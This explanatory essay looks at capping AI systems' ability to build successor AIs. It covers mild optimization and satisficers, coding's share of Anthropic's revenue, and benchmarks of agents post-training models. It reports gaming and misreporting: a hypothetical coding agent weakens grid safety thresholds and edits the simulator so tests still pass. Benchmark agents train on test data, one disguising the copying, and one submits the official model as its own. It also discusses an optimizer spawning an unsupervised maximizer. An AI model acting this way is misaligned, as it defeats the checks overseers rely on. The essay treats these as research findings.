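# Coding and machine-learning engineering: why the AI skill that earns most is also the one that builds new AI systems

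## Why would anyone want an AI system that is too weak to build another one?

A capability cap is a deliberate limit on what an artificial-intelligence (AI) system is able to do, rather than on what its owners permit it to do. Developers could try to cap almost any ability, such as knowledge of virology, skill at persuasion or the ability to build AI. A system with the last of these caps could still answer questions, draft letters and perhaps write ordinary programs, but it could not produce a *successor*, meaning an AI system that another AI system builds, trains or substantially improves.

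The idea of wanting an AI system too weak to build another one comes from theories about how hard a machine should try to reach its goal. It looks odd next to the ordinary business of AI companies, which compete to sell more capable systems to programmers and other customers.

### How hard should a machine try?

Imagine a program that plans the day's work in a canteen kitchen. It goes through thousands of possible plans, estimates how many meals each would put on the counter, and looks for a plan with a high number. The program is an *optimizer*, a system that searches for actions or outputs that score highly on some objective. (The usual definition, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), is narrower: it requires an explicit representation of the objective inside the system.)

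A *maximizer* is an optimizer that always takes the highest-scoring option it can find. A maximizer running a canteen, scored only on the number of meals, would make a very large number of meals that nobody wants to eat. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), the source of this example, also includes customer satisfaction in the score, and the highest-scoring feasible plan still gives up satisfaction completely. So the objective has to include everything people care about and also give each thing the right weight.

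A *mild optimizer* is a system designed to do well on its objective without pushing it to the extreme. In the canteen, it would stop searching once it found a plan that feeds everybody by one o'clock.

In their list of eight open problems in the safety of advanced machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) start from cases where a modest instruction gives no protection. A very capable system told to make only 1,000 paperclips may spend every resource it has on making sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors had no faults. They would like a system that does "not try so hard" and reaches its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough.

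The worry depends on a gap between the score and what people actually want, and some gaps are harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states when this is so. Write $G_H(\pi)$ for the true worth of a plan $\pi$ and $G_S(\pi)$ for the score that the system assigns to it. If the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on any available plan, then a system that maximizes the score ends up at most $2\varepsilon$ short of the best plan. (At worst it overrates its own choice by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the best one by $\varepsilon$.) This guarantee covers only what the evaluation measures, and it requires the error to be small on every available plan. Developers check a score on the plans they have thought of, and an error that is small there may be enormous on the strange plans that only a powerful search finds. The hope is that a mild optimizer stays closer to the plans somebody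 has checked.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that maximizes a fixed score on outcomes will bring about catastrophe if it is capable enough, unless the score carries a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A clumsy agent could not have done this, because it would have struggled to get even one change to the code accepted. The power grid is a thought experiment, and the theorem assumes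 that knowing the worth of one outcome (or one cluster of similar outcomes) reveals nothing about the worth of the others, which is surely too strong. Still, it is hard to dispute that a flawed objective does more damage when the agent pursuing it is more capable.

Weakness can therefore make an AI system mild. Taylor et al. wrote in 2016 that many AI systems of the time were mild simply because they lacked resources and ability, and that developers could rely on this less as systems improved.

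### What a restrained system might build

Suppose somebody builds an AI system that is restrained by design rather than by a lack of ability. It might still do its task by writing a program or training a model that has no restraint, which is known as the successor problem.

An early statement of this concern appears in *Mild optimization*, a reference article on GreaterWrong that began on Arbital, a website that explained AI safety theory. Its standard example of a mild system is one that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops, rather than filling the galaxies with pink cars. The article adds that if the system builds a second artificial general intelligence (a machine with a human breadth of abilities, or more) and the second one optimizes hard, the result must not count as mild, even if building it took the first system very little effort. It compares this to a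 clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work because that is easier. "Use little effort" therefore fails as a definition of mildness, because a system that delegates in this way uses very little effort itself.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a related argument earlier. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) he considered the *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level. With a target of nine paperclips, it is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. It sounds like an ideal mild optimizer. Armstrong's objection runs on one inequality. Let $U$ be the quantity that the agent cares about. Then

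$$E[U \mid \text{an agent maximizes } U] \ \ge\ E[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U],$$

because the maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected $U$, and the satisficer sometimes makes another. (He sets aside the special case where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.) Now suppose that the satisficer has some complicated strategy that would reach its target. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to that. The maximizer will do at least as well. If the conversion is simple and the strategy is complicated, conversion is the easier way to the target.

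A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would have to accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 8 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 9 = 8.5$, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the ten and could expect $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 8 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 10 = 9$, so she rewrites herself as one.

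Other commenters objected, with some merit, that a satisficer has no need to change if it already expects to reach its target. And if an agent's utility function gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, the agent gains nothing by holding out for a tenth. Armstrong replied that this second kind of agent is already a maximizer with a bounded objective, and he and his critic eventually agreed that their remaining disagreement was about terminology.

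The word "want" in his title is probably too strong. The inequality ranks the maximizer at least as high, but a satisficer by definition ignores rankings above its threshold, so outside cases like Sally's it is indifferent to conversion. That indifference is still a safety problem, because the satisficer's rule gives it no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer or making one. Which acceptable option it takes depends on how it breaks ties, or on which one it thinks of first. One commenter thought the real danger was a satisficer that builds a maximizing helper to gather resources, reaches its target, and leaves the helper running with nobody in charge of it.

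According to the article on GreaterWrong, satisficing is "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable". A satisficer can approve of building another satisficer, but it can just as readily approve of something else. The article suggests a partial repair, the quantilizer, which is a mild optimizer that picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, and so is not as ready to build a more powerful optimizer. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a design anyone could build.

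The successor problem comes up in the ordinary work of any AI system whose job includes training models, even if the system never rewrites its own decision rule. Engineers make a modern AI system by running a learning algorithm, which adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a model until the model scores well. *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts the learning algorithm as an optimizer, so a person or AI system that writes a training program and runs it has set an optimizer going.

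By Armstrong's condition, a satisficer has reason to convert itself into a maximizer only when doing so is easier than the original task. Training a strong model today takes expertise and a great deal of computing, so for most tasks it is much harder than doing the task directly. That difference shrinks as a system gets better at building AI.

### Taking away the ability instead

One reason to cap an AI system's capability is that a system unable to build optimizers does not need a motive to refrain from building them. Another approach is to keep working on motives until somebody finds a design that reliably declines to build an unrestrained successor.

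Game makers have long capped AI in a small way. Taylor et al. note that they restrict how deeply a computer opponent may search, because a chess program at full strength is no fun to play. They also explain why capping gets harder with more capable systems. Tuning a system's abilities until it can achieve only good-enough results might work, they write, provided that the system does not modify itself or hand its computation over to something outside. Otherwise, the limit applies to the system but not to whatever it makes. A cap on successor-building is meant to meet this condition directly, by removing the skills a system would need to improve itself or delegate.

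A cap differs from a prohibition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which sorts the arguments that a developer can give for a system's safety, contrasts a system that could cause serious harm but operates under restrictions with a system that could not cause it however anyone modified or used it. The first argument has to assume, among other things, that no one will steal the model or remove the restrictions. The second doesn't. (The paper also files a model's trained refusals under the second heading. That seems generous, since a model that refuses to do something may still know how.)

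*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of research directions, proposes work on AI systems limited in autonomy, range of subjects, or intelligence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps these categories and gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver and acts on its own, but poses a negligible risk of escaping control because it can only drive. In coding, a limit on subjects would produce a system that can write letters but not programs, or web pages but not training code. A limit on intelligence would produce a mediocre programmer. A limit on autonomy would mostly restrict what the system may do without permission, leaving its coding skill intact.

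Every version of the cap assumes that a system can be weak enough to be safe and still be worth having. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted this in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the method "stunting". According to a summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a system that is stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software, while one that is stunted too little overcomes its handicap. Narrowing what the system learns may not help either, because a clever system can infer a good deal from data that looked narrow to the people who chose it.

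There is a more hopeful result in Marklund and colleagues' paper, under the name of Goldilocks' Law. They start from a baseline $P_0$, a spread of policies that make no use of information about the world or about what people want, and let the agent depart from it only so far. The agent chooses the distribution $P$ that maximizes

$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected score}) - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

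where the second term is a standard measure of how far $P$ has moved from the baseline, and $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. They prove that however little information about human preferences the designers manage to convey, there is some score within that budget and some positive $\lambda$ for which the true result is better, on average, than the baseline. (The baseline policies must differ among themselves in real worth, or there would be nothing to gain by choosing between them.) So a useful middle exists. The theorem leaves open how much better the middle is, though, and it could be very slightly better. Also, $\lambda$ is a single dial for the whole agent. Nothing in the proof concerns a dial for one skill, such as writing training code, with everything else left alone.

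In *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested preventing runaway self-improvement by making certain subjects taboo for an AI, among them computers, chip design and structured programming languages. The participant conceded that such a system would be of limited use but thought it would make an excellent service robot. Another replied that the taboo might be impossible, because understanding structure is probably an integral part of general intelligence. Neither seems to have worried about how much value the system would lose. A household robot loses little of its value if it can't program. Whether the same is true of a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, which can write both prose and computer code) depends on which skills people pay for and on what "programming" covers.

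### Three tasks and three skills

It covers at least two different things, and people often run a third together with them.

*Software engineering* is designing, writing, testing and maintaining programs of any kind. For example, a web form might reject every surname that contains an apostrophe. An engineer reproduces the fault, finds and corrects the rule that checks names, and adds a test to catch the fault if it returns. The job may take twenty minutes, and the engineer can confirm that the fix worked by submitting the form with a name like O'Brien.

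*Machine-learning engineering* is the part of software engineering that covers preparing data and training and evaluating models. Suppose a training run on several hundred processors crashes every night at about the same point. The engineer reads the logs, guesses at the cause, changes some code and tries again, as with the web form. But the cause may be a damaged batch of data, a number too large for its format, or one faulty processor, and testing each guess can take hours on expensive machines. A worse problem is when nothing crashes but the model learns less than it should. To notice that, the engineer has to know what healthy training looks like.

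*Research judgement* is the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. For example, a laboratory may have five ideas for a large training run but enough computing power for only one run this quarter. If two of the ideas did well in small trials, one of them suspiciously well, the laboratory has to decide which to use. It can't settle the choice by running a test suite, and it may not learn for months whether it chose well.

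Machine-learning engineering is a specialized part of coding. Someone who can repair the training run can very likely fix the form, but many people who fix forms for a living could not repair the run. Research judgement is separate from both skills because it requires no code, and a system that had it but couldn't program could still tell human engineers what to build. The three tasks also contribute differently to building a successor. Fixing the form contributes nothing directly, repairing the run is part of the building, and choosing what to train determines what kind of successor it will be. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) lists code, optimization, hardware use and data curation among the parts of AI development that AI systems can help automate, and nearly all of that is engineering.

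The objection to capping an AI system's ability to build successors is that coding is both its most valuable skill and the one most relevant to building them, so a cap that made the system safe in this respect would make it hardly worth selling. These two claims need separate evidence. The claim about value depends on revenue and use, and it could be false, or true only of simple coding such as building web forms. The claim about relevance depends on how people actually make AI systems, and it could be false if the scarce ingredient is research judgement or computing power. If either claim is false, a developer might be able to cap the dangerous skill without losing too much revenue. If both are true of the same kind of coding, the developer would have to give up the skill its customers pay most for.

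## How much of the commercial value of language models comes from coding?

The claim that coding is the most valuable skill could be about use, revenue, willingness to pay or the worth of the finished work, and it may be true of one and false of another. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot for dinner recipes and pay nothing, while one programmer pays $200 to have it repair a payroll program. Coding then brings in all of the chatbot's revenue but makes up very little of its use. The programmer might have been willing to pay $2,000. The repaired program might save an employer far more than that, or nobody might ever run it.

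Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. This is a weakness because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, while its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has many more users among the general public.

### What people use the models for

Anthropic tracks the use of Claude in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. For the January and March 2026 reports, it sampled a week of anonymized conversations and used software to match each one to a task in O*NET, a US government catalog of what people in each occupation do. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations serve as a rough measure of coding, since Anthropic describes most of them as coding.

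Coding tasks made up 34% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat site, in November 2025, down from a peak of 40% in March, according to the company's January report, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic 2026). Their share was larger, at 46%, in traffic through the application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to Claude. The most common single task in both places was correcting errors in software, which accounted for 6% of conversations on the site and one in ten API records.

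*Learning curves*, Anthropic's March report (2026), sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February, and put coding at 35% of those on Claude.ai. The report's own comparison over time shows coding's share falling by 18% on Claude.ai since August 2025 and growing by 14% in the API. The 35% figure looks like a small rise, but Anthropic had switched to a newer edition of the occupational codes. Much of the work had moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which sends its requests through the API. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Claude Code breaks a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each as a separate task, so one long job can be counted several times.

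For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the one-week sample with continuous sampling and classified each conversation by what it produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of conversations in chat and in Cowork, an agent for office work. Written documents and conversational answers, such as explanations and advice, each made up about a third. The share for code is about half February's figure for coding, but the two aren't comparable because the method changed. If someone asks why a program crashes and gets a paragraph in reply, the old method counted a computer task and the new one counts an explanation. The new figure also leaves out Claude Code. The same report says that about 30% of survey respondents work in computer and mathematical occupations, and calls this comparable to those occupations' share of Claude usage, which suggests that coding's share had not changed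 much since February.

ChatGPT's users do far less coding than Claude's. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) applied automated classifiers to a sample of messages from OpenAI's consumer plans and found that 4.2% concerned computer programming. The data exclude business accounts and the API, where coding is probably more common, and predate most of the growth in coding agents. But ChatGPT has many more users. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4% would use Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. If users of the two were equally active, and coding's share stayed at 4.2% for ChatGPT and 35% for Claude, coding would make up about 8% of their combined use. This calculation combines data from different dates and treats messages and conversations as equivalent,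 but correcting it seems unlikely to make programming the main use of chatbots. If value is measured by number of users, coding is not the most valuable use of language models.

These shares also don't separate machine-learning engineering from other programming. Fixing a web form and fixing a training run both count as correcting errors in software. The March report lists AI research among the tasks whose users have been using Claude the longest, but Anthropic gives no share for it.

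### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering, reports revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. An amended filing on 2 November added third-quarter revenue of $16.9 billion, according to Cabot Wealth's investment commentary *Anthropic’s S-1*.

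The revenue note in Anthropic's accounts divides revenue by how customers pay and has no line for coding, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In the first half of 2026, usage charges brought in $13.06 billion and subscriptions $3.22 billion. Programmers pay in both ways, so coding's share has to be worked out from other sources.

In August 2025, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had a run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) above $500 million, out of more than $5 billion for the whole company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid ‘Exponential Growth in Demand’*. That is about a tenth. By February 2026 the tool's run rate had passed $2.5 billion, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, who calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth. The newsletter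 Understanding AI puts Anthropic's total revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.7 billion, or $18.8 billion a year, which would make Claude Code's share roughly 13%.

Coding as a whole must bring in more than that, because other companies build coding tools on Claude and pay for it through the API. A rough estimate is possible if one assumes that revenue follows traffic. Usage charges are about 80% of revenue, and coding was about half of API traffic in February. Subscriptions are the other 20%, and coding was 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. Then

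$$0.80 \times 0.50 + 0.20 \times 0.35 = 0.47,$$

or a little under half of Anthropic's revenue. This could be well off. Coding jobs tend to be long and to run on the most expensive models, which would push the share up. On the other hand, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue arrives through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose customers don't appear in the API sample and may do less coding. Anything from a third to two thirds seems believable.

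A few large buyers could also shift the figure. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, two customers whom Anthropic does not name each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, and the five largest together supplied about 25% in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them sells a coding tool and moves to another supplier, coding's share of Anthropic's revenue will drop even if programmers' demand for AI stays the same.

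A small part of the revenue probably comes from people building rival AI systems. Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these include other AI laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. The accounts leave out the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic, where each version helps to build the next, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

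Figures for the competing products are much less reliable. *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, a post that looks like marketing by a firm that sells usage data, puts the annual revenue of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, at more than $3 billion. It also reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 5 million weekly users in June 2026. Both numbers need confirmation from a better source. Even if they are right, weekly users are a poor guide to revenue, since one ChatGPT subscription can pay for both chat and coding. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's and OpenAI's would also count some money twice, because Cursor buys models from other companies.

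The evidence about business customers is better. In April 2026, Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time in the number of businesses paying for its products, according to data from the corporate-spending company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). MediaPost adds that enterprises supply more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Consumer uses such as finding recipes are therefore unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead. General office work could explain it, though, and the accounts don't separate that work from coding.

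### What customers are willing to pay

The prospectus contains one direct comparison between people who code with Claude and people who don't. In the third quarter of 2026, users of Claude Enterprise (the version for large organizations) who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did cost about 20 times as much. In the summary above its article, 华尔街见闻 makes the much stronger claim that users of Claude Code spend 20 times as much as ordinary users.

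The comparison is between the heaviest coders and the average non-coder. If the average non-coder spent $75, the heaviest 5% of Claude Code users spent $1,500 each, and the other 95% spent nothing, the average coder would spend $0.05 \times \$1{,}500 = \$75$, the same as the average non-coder. The other 95% must spend something, so coders do spend more on average, but the published figure is consistent with either a twofold or a tenfold gap. It does show that a small group of programmers spends an amount that would be remarkable for office software.

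Customers also pick more expensive models for code. Opus was Anthropic's most capable and most expensive class of model at the time of the March report. Among paying users of Claude.ai, it handled 55% of computer and mathematical tasks, 51% of all tasks and 45% of educational ones. The difference is modest, but it is wider among API customers, who pay for each request. Opus's share of their use rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 an hour that a human would earn for the task, compared with 1.5 points on Claude.ai. In the June figures, Opus served 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork, but chat includes many people on free accounts, who can't choose freely among the models.

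Coding also uses more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. A customer who pays by the token will therefore pay more for an app than for an explanation, even if both are worth the same to her.

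An AI consultant told Axios about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. In the same article, Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, describes the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential" and growing. But Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900% among its business customers. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*, in The Indian Express, explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year ago would now spend about $900. This suggests that most of them are satisfied with what they are getting. However, the figure covers every product and leaves out individual subscribers, so it can't show whether the increase came from coding.

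Customers also pay less than they would be willing to, because competition and efficiency lower prices, so revenue can fall while the skill remains just as valuable. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. At that rate, a customer who buys the same number of tasks as before pays Anthropic about 40% less, though the code is worth as much to her.

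### What the extra code is worth

Anthropic estimates the value of a task from the hourly wage of the American workers who do it. On that measure, the average task on Claude.ai was worth $49.30 an hour in November 2025 and $47.90 in February 2026. Part of the drop came from coding work moving to the API, where the average rose. Wages measure the cost of having a person do the work, which equals the work's value only if somebody would have paid a person to do it. Many of the programs that people now make with an agent would not otherwise exist, perhaps because they weren't worth a programmer's wage.

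Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem. In the June report, work in better-paid occupations generally uses more tokens, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about their tasks use only about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist checking whether two drugs are safe together needs a short answer, which may be very valuable.

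Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether extra coding leads to finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised releases, meaning new versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. At the top of that range, coding activity per release more than doubled. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), adds that downloads did not rise to match.

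The most likely explanation is that writing code is only one of the steps. People still have to review it, test it with the rest of the product and decide whether customers want it, and they don't work 2.8 times as fast just because they receive more code. Each release may also contain more than before, or some of the new code may be experiments that people throw away. Counting releases also misses some value, since a company that fixes its own payroll program has nothing to publish. A 30% rise in finished products would still be a big success in most industries, but using the growth in code, or in spending on code, to measure the growth in value probably overstates it several times over.

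There is only thin evidence on whether coding is worth more than the other things that language models produce. Cabot Wealth's commentary reviews the customer stories that Anthropic chose for its prospectus, and finds the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences but weak elsewhere in the economy. Anthropic had good reason to pick its best examples, so the weak results are informative. Still, this is one investment writer's reading of a sales document. It supports the view that coding is among the most productive uses, and suggests that work in the life sciences may be another.

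### Is coding's lead shrinking?

Coding has become a smaller share of use on Claude.ai, the public chat site, as people use it for a wider mix of tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations there in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026, partly because new users were asking about sports results and home repairs. Some of the decline happened because users moved their coding to Claude Code. In the API, the ten most common tasks made up 33% of traffic in February 2026, up from 28% in August 2025.

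Other paid work is growing in the API too. Office and administrative tasks reached 13% of its traffic in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. Sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share in the three months to February, as did automated trading, in which Claude watches markets and proposes investments. Rijo also quotes Anthropic's statement that Cowork, which appeared in January 2026, was adopted faster than Claude Code was at the same stage. Faster early adoption doesn't imply equal revenue, and Cowork had the advantage of launching when many companies already paid for Claude.

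In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic published in June 2026, fixing existing code made up a declining share of the work. It had been the most common task in the January report. The shift narrows coding's lead only insofar as the new work isn't programming, and some of it clearly isn't. The June edition of the Economic Index includes people who use Claude Code to write blog posts, typically with a single instruction, while the same job takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork.

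Anthropic's revenue grew by almost 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by about 45% between the second and third. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is close to saturation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on a run of models that users disliked, strong competition from OpenAI and perhaps the season, and expects growth to pick up again. The slowdown is weak evidence about overall demand for coding agents, because a customer who leaves Claude Code for Codex is still paying for coding. Showing whether that demand is running out would require revenue figures by type of work from several companies.

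Until somebody publishes that, the best guess is that coding remains the largest source of business spending on language models, but its share is slowly falling as spending on office work catches up. Part of that decline may only reflect coding being counted as office work. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Cowork as an agent that reads files, operates applications and carries out business tasks while "the underlying code is abstracted away". When an accountant has Cowork reconcile two spreadsheets, it may write a program she never sees, and her employer will record the expense under accounting.

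## What skills does it take to build a new AI system, and do today's agents have them?

The objection to a cap also depends on coding being the skill needed to build successors. Whether it is depends on the kind of successor. An AI system trying to make an optimizer can write a program around an existing model, further train a model that someone else has published, or train a new model from scratch. The first may cost a few dollars and the last around a hundred million, and each requires a different mix of skills.

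### Three ways to build an optimizer

The easiest way to build a new AI system is to put a scaffold around an existing model. A *scaffold* is an ordinary program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop. Suppose someone wants an agent that sets prices in an online umbrella shop to earn as much as possible. The builder writes a program that sends the model last week's sales with a request for price changes, updates the website, and repeats the process a week later with the new figures. The program also has to handle a website that doesn't respond, or a reply that sets a price of zero. This is software engineering, not much harder than repairing a web form. Writing the instructions to the model takes clear English and some trial and error. The builder doesn't train a model, so the only computing cost is the fee for using the existing one.

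A better scaffold can make the same model much more capable. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents train small language models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one, although the second figure comes from a single run. Agents can also improve scaffolds. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment called the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system keeps versions according to their scores on programming tests. However, a scaffold adds little knowledge that the model lacks, so the model available to the builder limits the result.

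The second way is to post-train an open base model, one that its developer has published for anyone to download. A *base model* is a language model after its first, general training, when it has learned to do little besides continue a text. Asked for the capital of France, it may reply with more quiz questions, because quiz questions often come in lists. *Post-training* is the later training that makes it follow instructions and solve tasks.

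The builder first collects examples of good answers, throws out bad or repeated ones and converts the rest to the exact format the model requires. The model then learns to imitate these examples, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. The builder may then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. Finally, the builder tests the model on new questions, reads its mistakes and decides what to change. Preparing the data takes software engineering and knowledge of what training data should look like. Running the training takes machine-learning engineering. Deciding what to change takes research judgement, though a builder who can make many attempts may be able to rely on trial and error instead. The cheapest version of this process needs one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does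 most of the arithmetic in AI, for a few hours and costs about $30. Companies' own post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours.

The third way is to pretrain a frontier model, which means giving a new model its general training and making it about as capable as the world's best. The builder gathers and cleans trillions of words of text, chooses the model's size, internal design and data mixture, writes code that splits the work among thousands of GPUs, and keeps them running together for weeks or months. The new model then needs post-training. Handling the data and running the machines are engineering, at a scale few engineers have worked at. Choosing the design and data mixture is mostly research judgement. Meta reported using about 31 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. That would cost over $90 million at $3 an hour, the top of the rental price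 range that Rank and colleagues assume. The best models have probably become more expensive to train since then.

### Ten hours with one GPU

Most public experiments in which an agent is given the whole job of making a model focus on post-training. PostTrainBench, from March 2026, pairs each of four small base models with each of seven tests, including school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming, and function calling (writing the exact command that makes another program do something). The models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each of the 28 combinations, an agent gets the base model, internet access and ten hours on one GPU, but no starter code or training data. It may use any method except training on the test's questions or submitting a different model.

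In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach the base model Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent found a public set of programming examples, wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test, and began training on the remaining 203,000. The command timed out after almost six hours, with training 38% complete. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and trained again, found a missing configuration file that had stopped the tests from running, and used its last hour for another round of training. Gemma went from solving none of the problems to solving 37%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

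The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 23.2% across all the combinations. The untrained base models averaged 7.5%, and the instruction-tuned versions that the models' own developers had released averaged 51.1%. These are weighted averages, in which test $i$ has the weight

$$w_i \ \propto\ \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

so a test counts for more if official post-training improved it less.

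Much of the gain came from teaching the models what an answer should look like. Rank and colleagues found that the same base models score 18.1% without further training if the prompt includes a few worked examples, about 5 points behind the best agent. On function calling, the agent scored 75.9%, against 1.7% for the base models with worked examples. Under the benchmark's weights, that test alone adds 5.5 points to the agent's lead. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of the agent's work therefore improved scores slightly less than adding worked examples to the prompt.

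Agents did beat the official versions in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent trained its model for that one test, while Google needed a general-purpose assistant. Scores were also rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 scored about six months later.

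An automated judge looked for rule-breaking and gave the untrained model's score to any run it flagged. It flagged 12 of the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the best agent, mostly for training on material from the programming test. In one case the agent had changed the names of the functions it copied, which left the problems the same but made the copying harder to spot. An agent running Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and then submitted the official version instead.

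Outside a test, downloading the official version would be the sensible choice, since it is free and takes minutes. A builder would need the skill that PostTrainBench measures only to get something that no published model provides.

### Four agents with 32 GPUs

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a much larger attempt. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 worked as a team for 104 hours, each with a server of eight GPUs. Their goal was to raise the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, an open base model with 4 billion parameters, as high as possible on six tasks: mathematics, logic puzzles, code, general knowledge, following instructions, and household chores in a text-based game. One model had to do all six. The agents could not call or download another model to act as a teacher, and nobody gave them research advice. A second set of tests, which the agents did not know about,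 covered the same six abilities with different material.

On the visible tests, the base model scored 15.9, the agents' model 67.3, and the vendor's own post-trained version 66.5. On the hidden tests, the same three models scored 9.2, 48.2 and 47.9. The agents' leads over the vendor are both well within the margin of error, so the results are best read as a tie.

The draw depends on the household chores task, where the agents' model scored 95.6 on the visible tests and the vendor's scored 81.8. Without that task, the agents' model trails by 1.8 points on the visible tests and 1.2 on the hidden ones. It is clearly worse at logic puzzles (63.0 against 79.5) and mathematics (38.4 against 44.2). The vendor also publishes versions of the same size that write out their reasoning before they answer, and the better of these scores 80.5 and 63.0. Still, the agents built a general-purpose model about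 as good as a professional product from July 2025.

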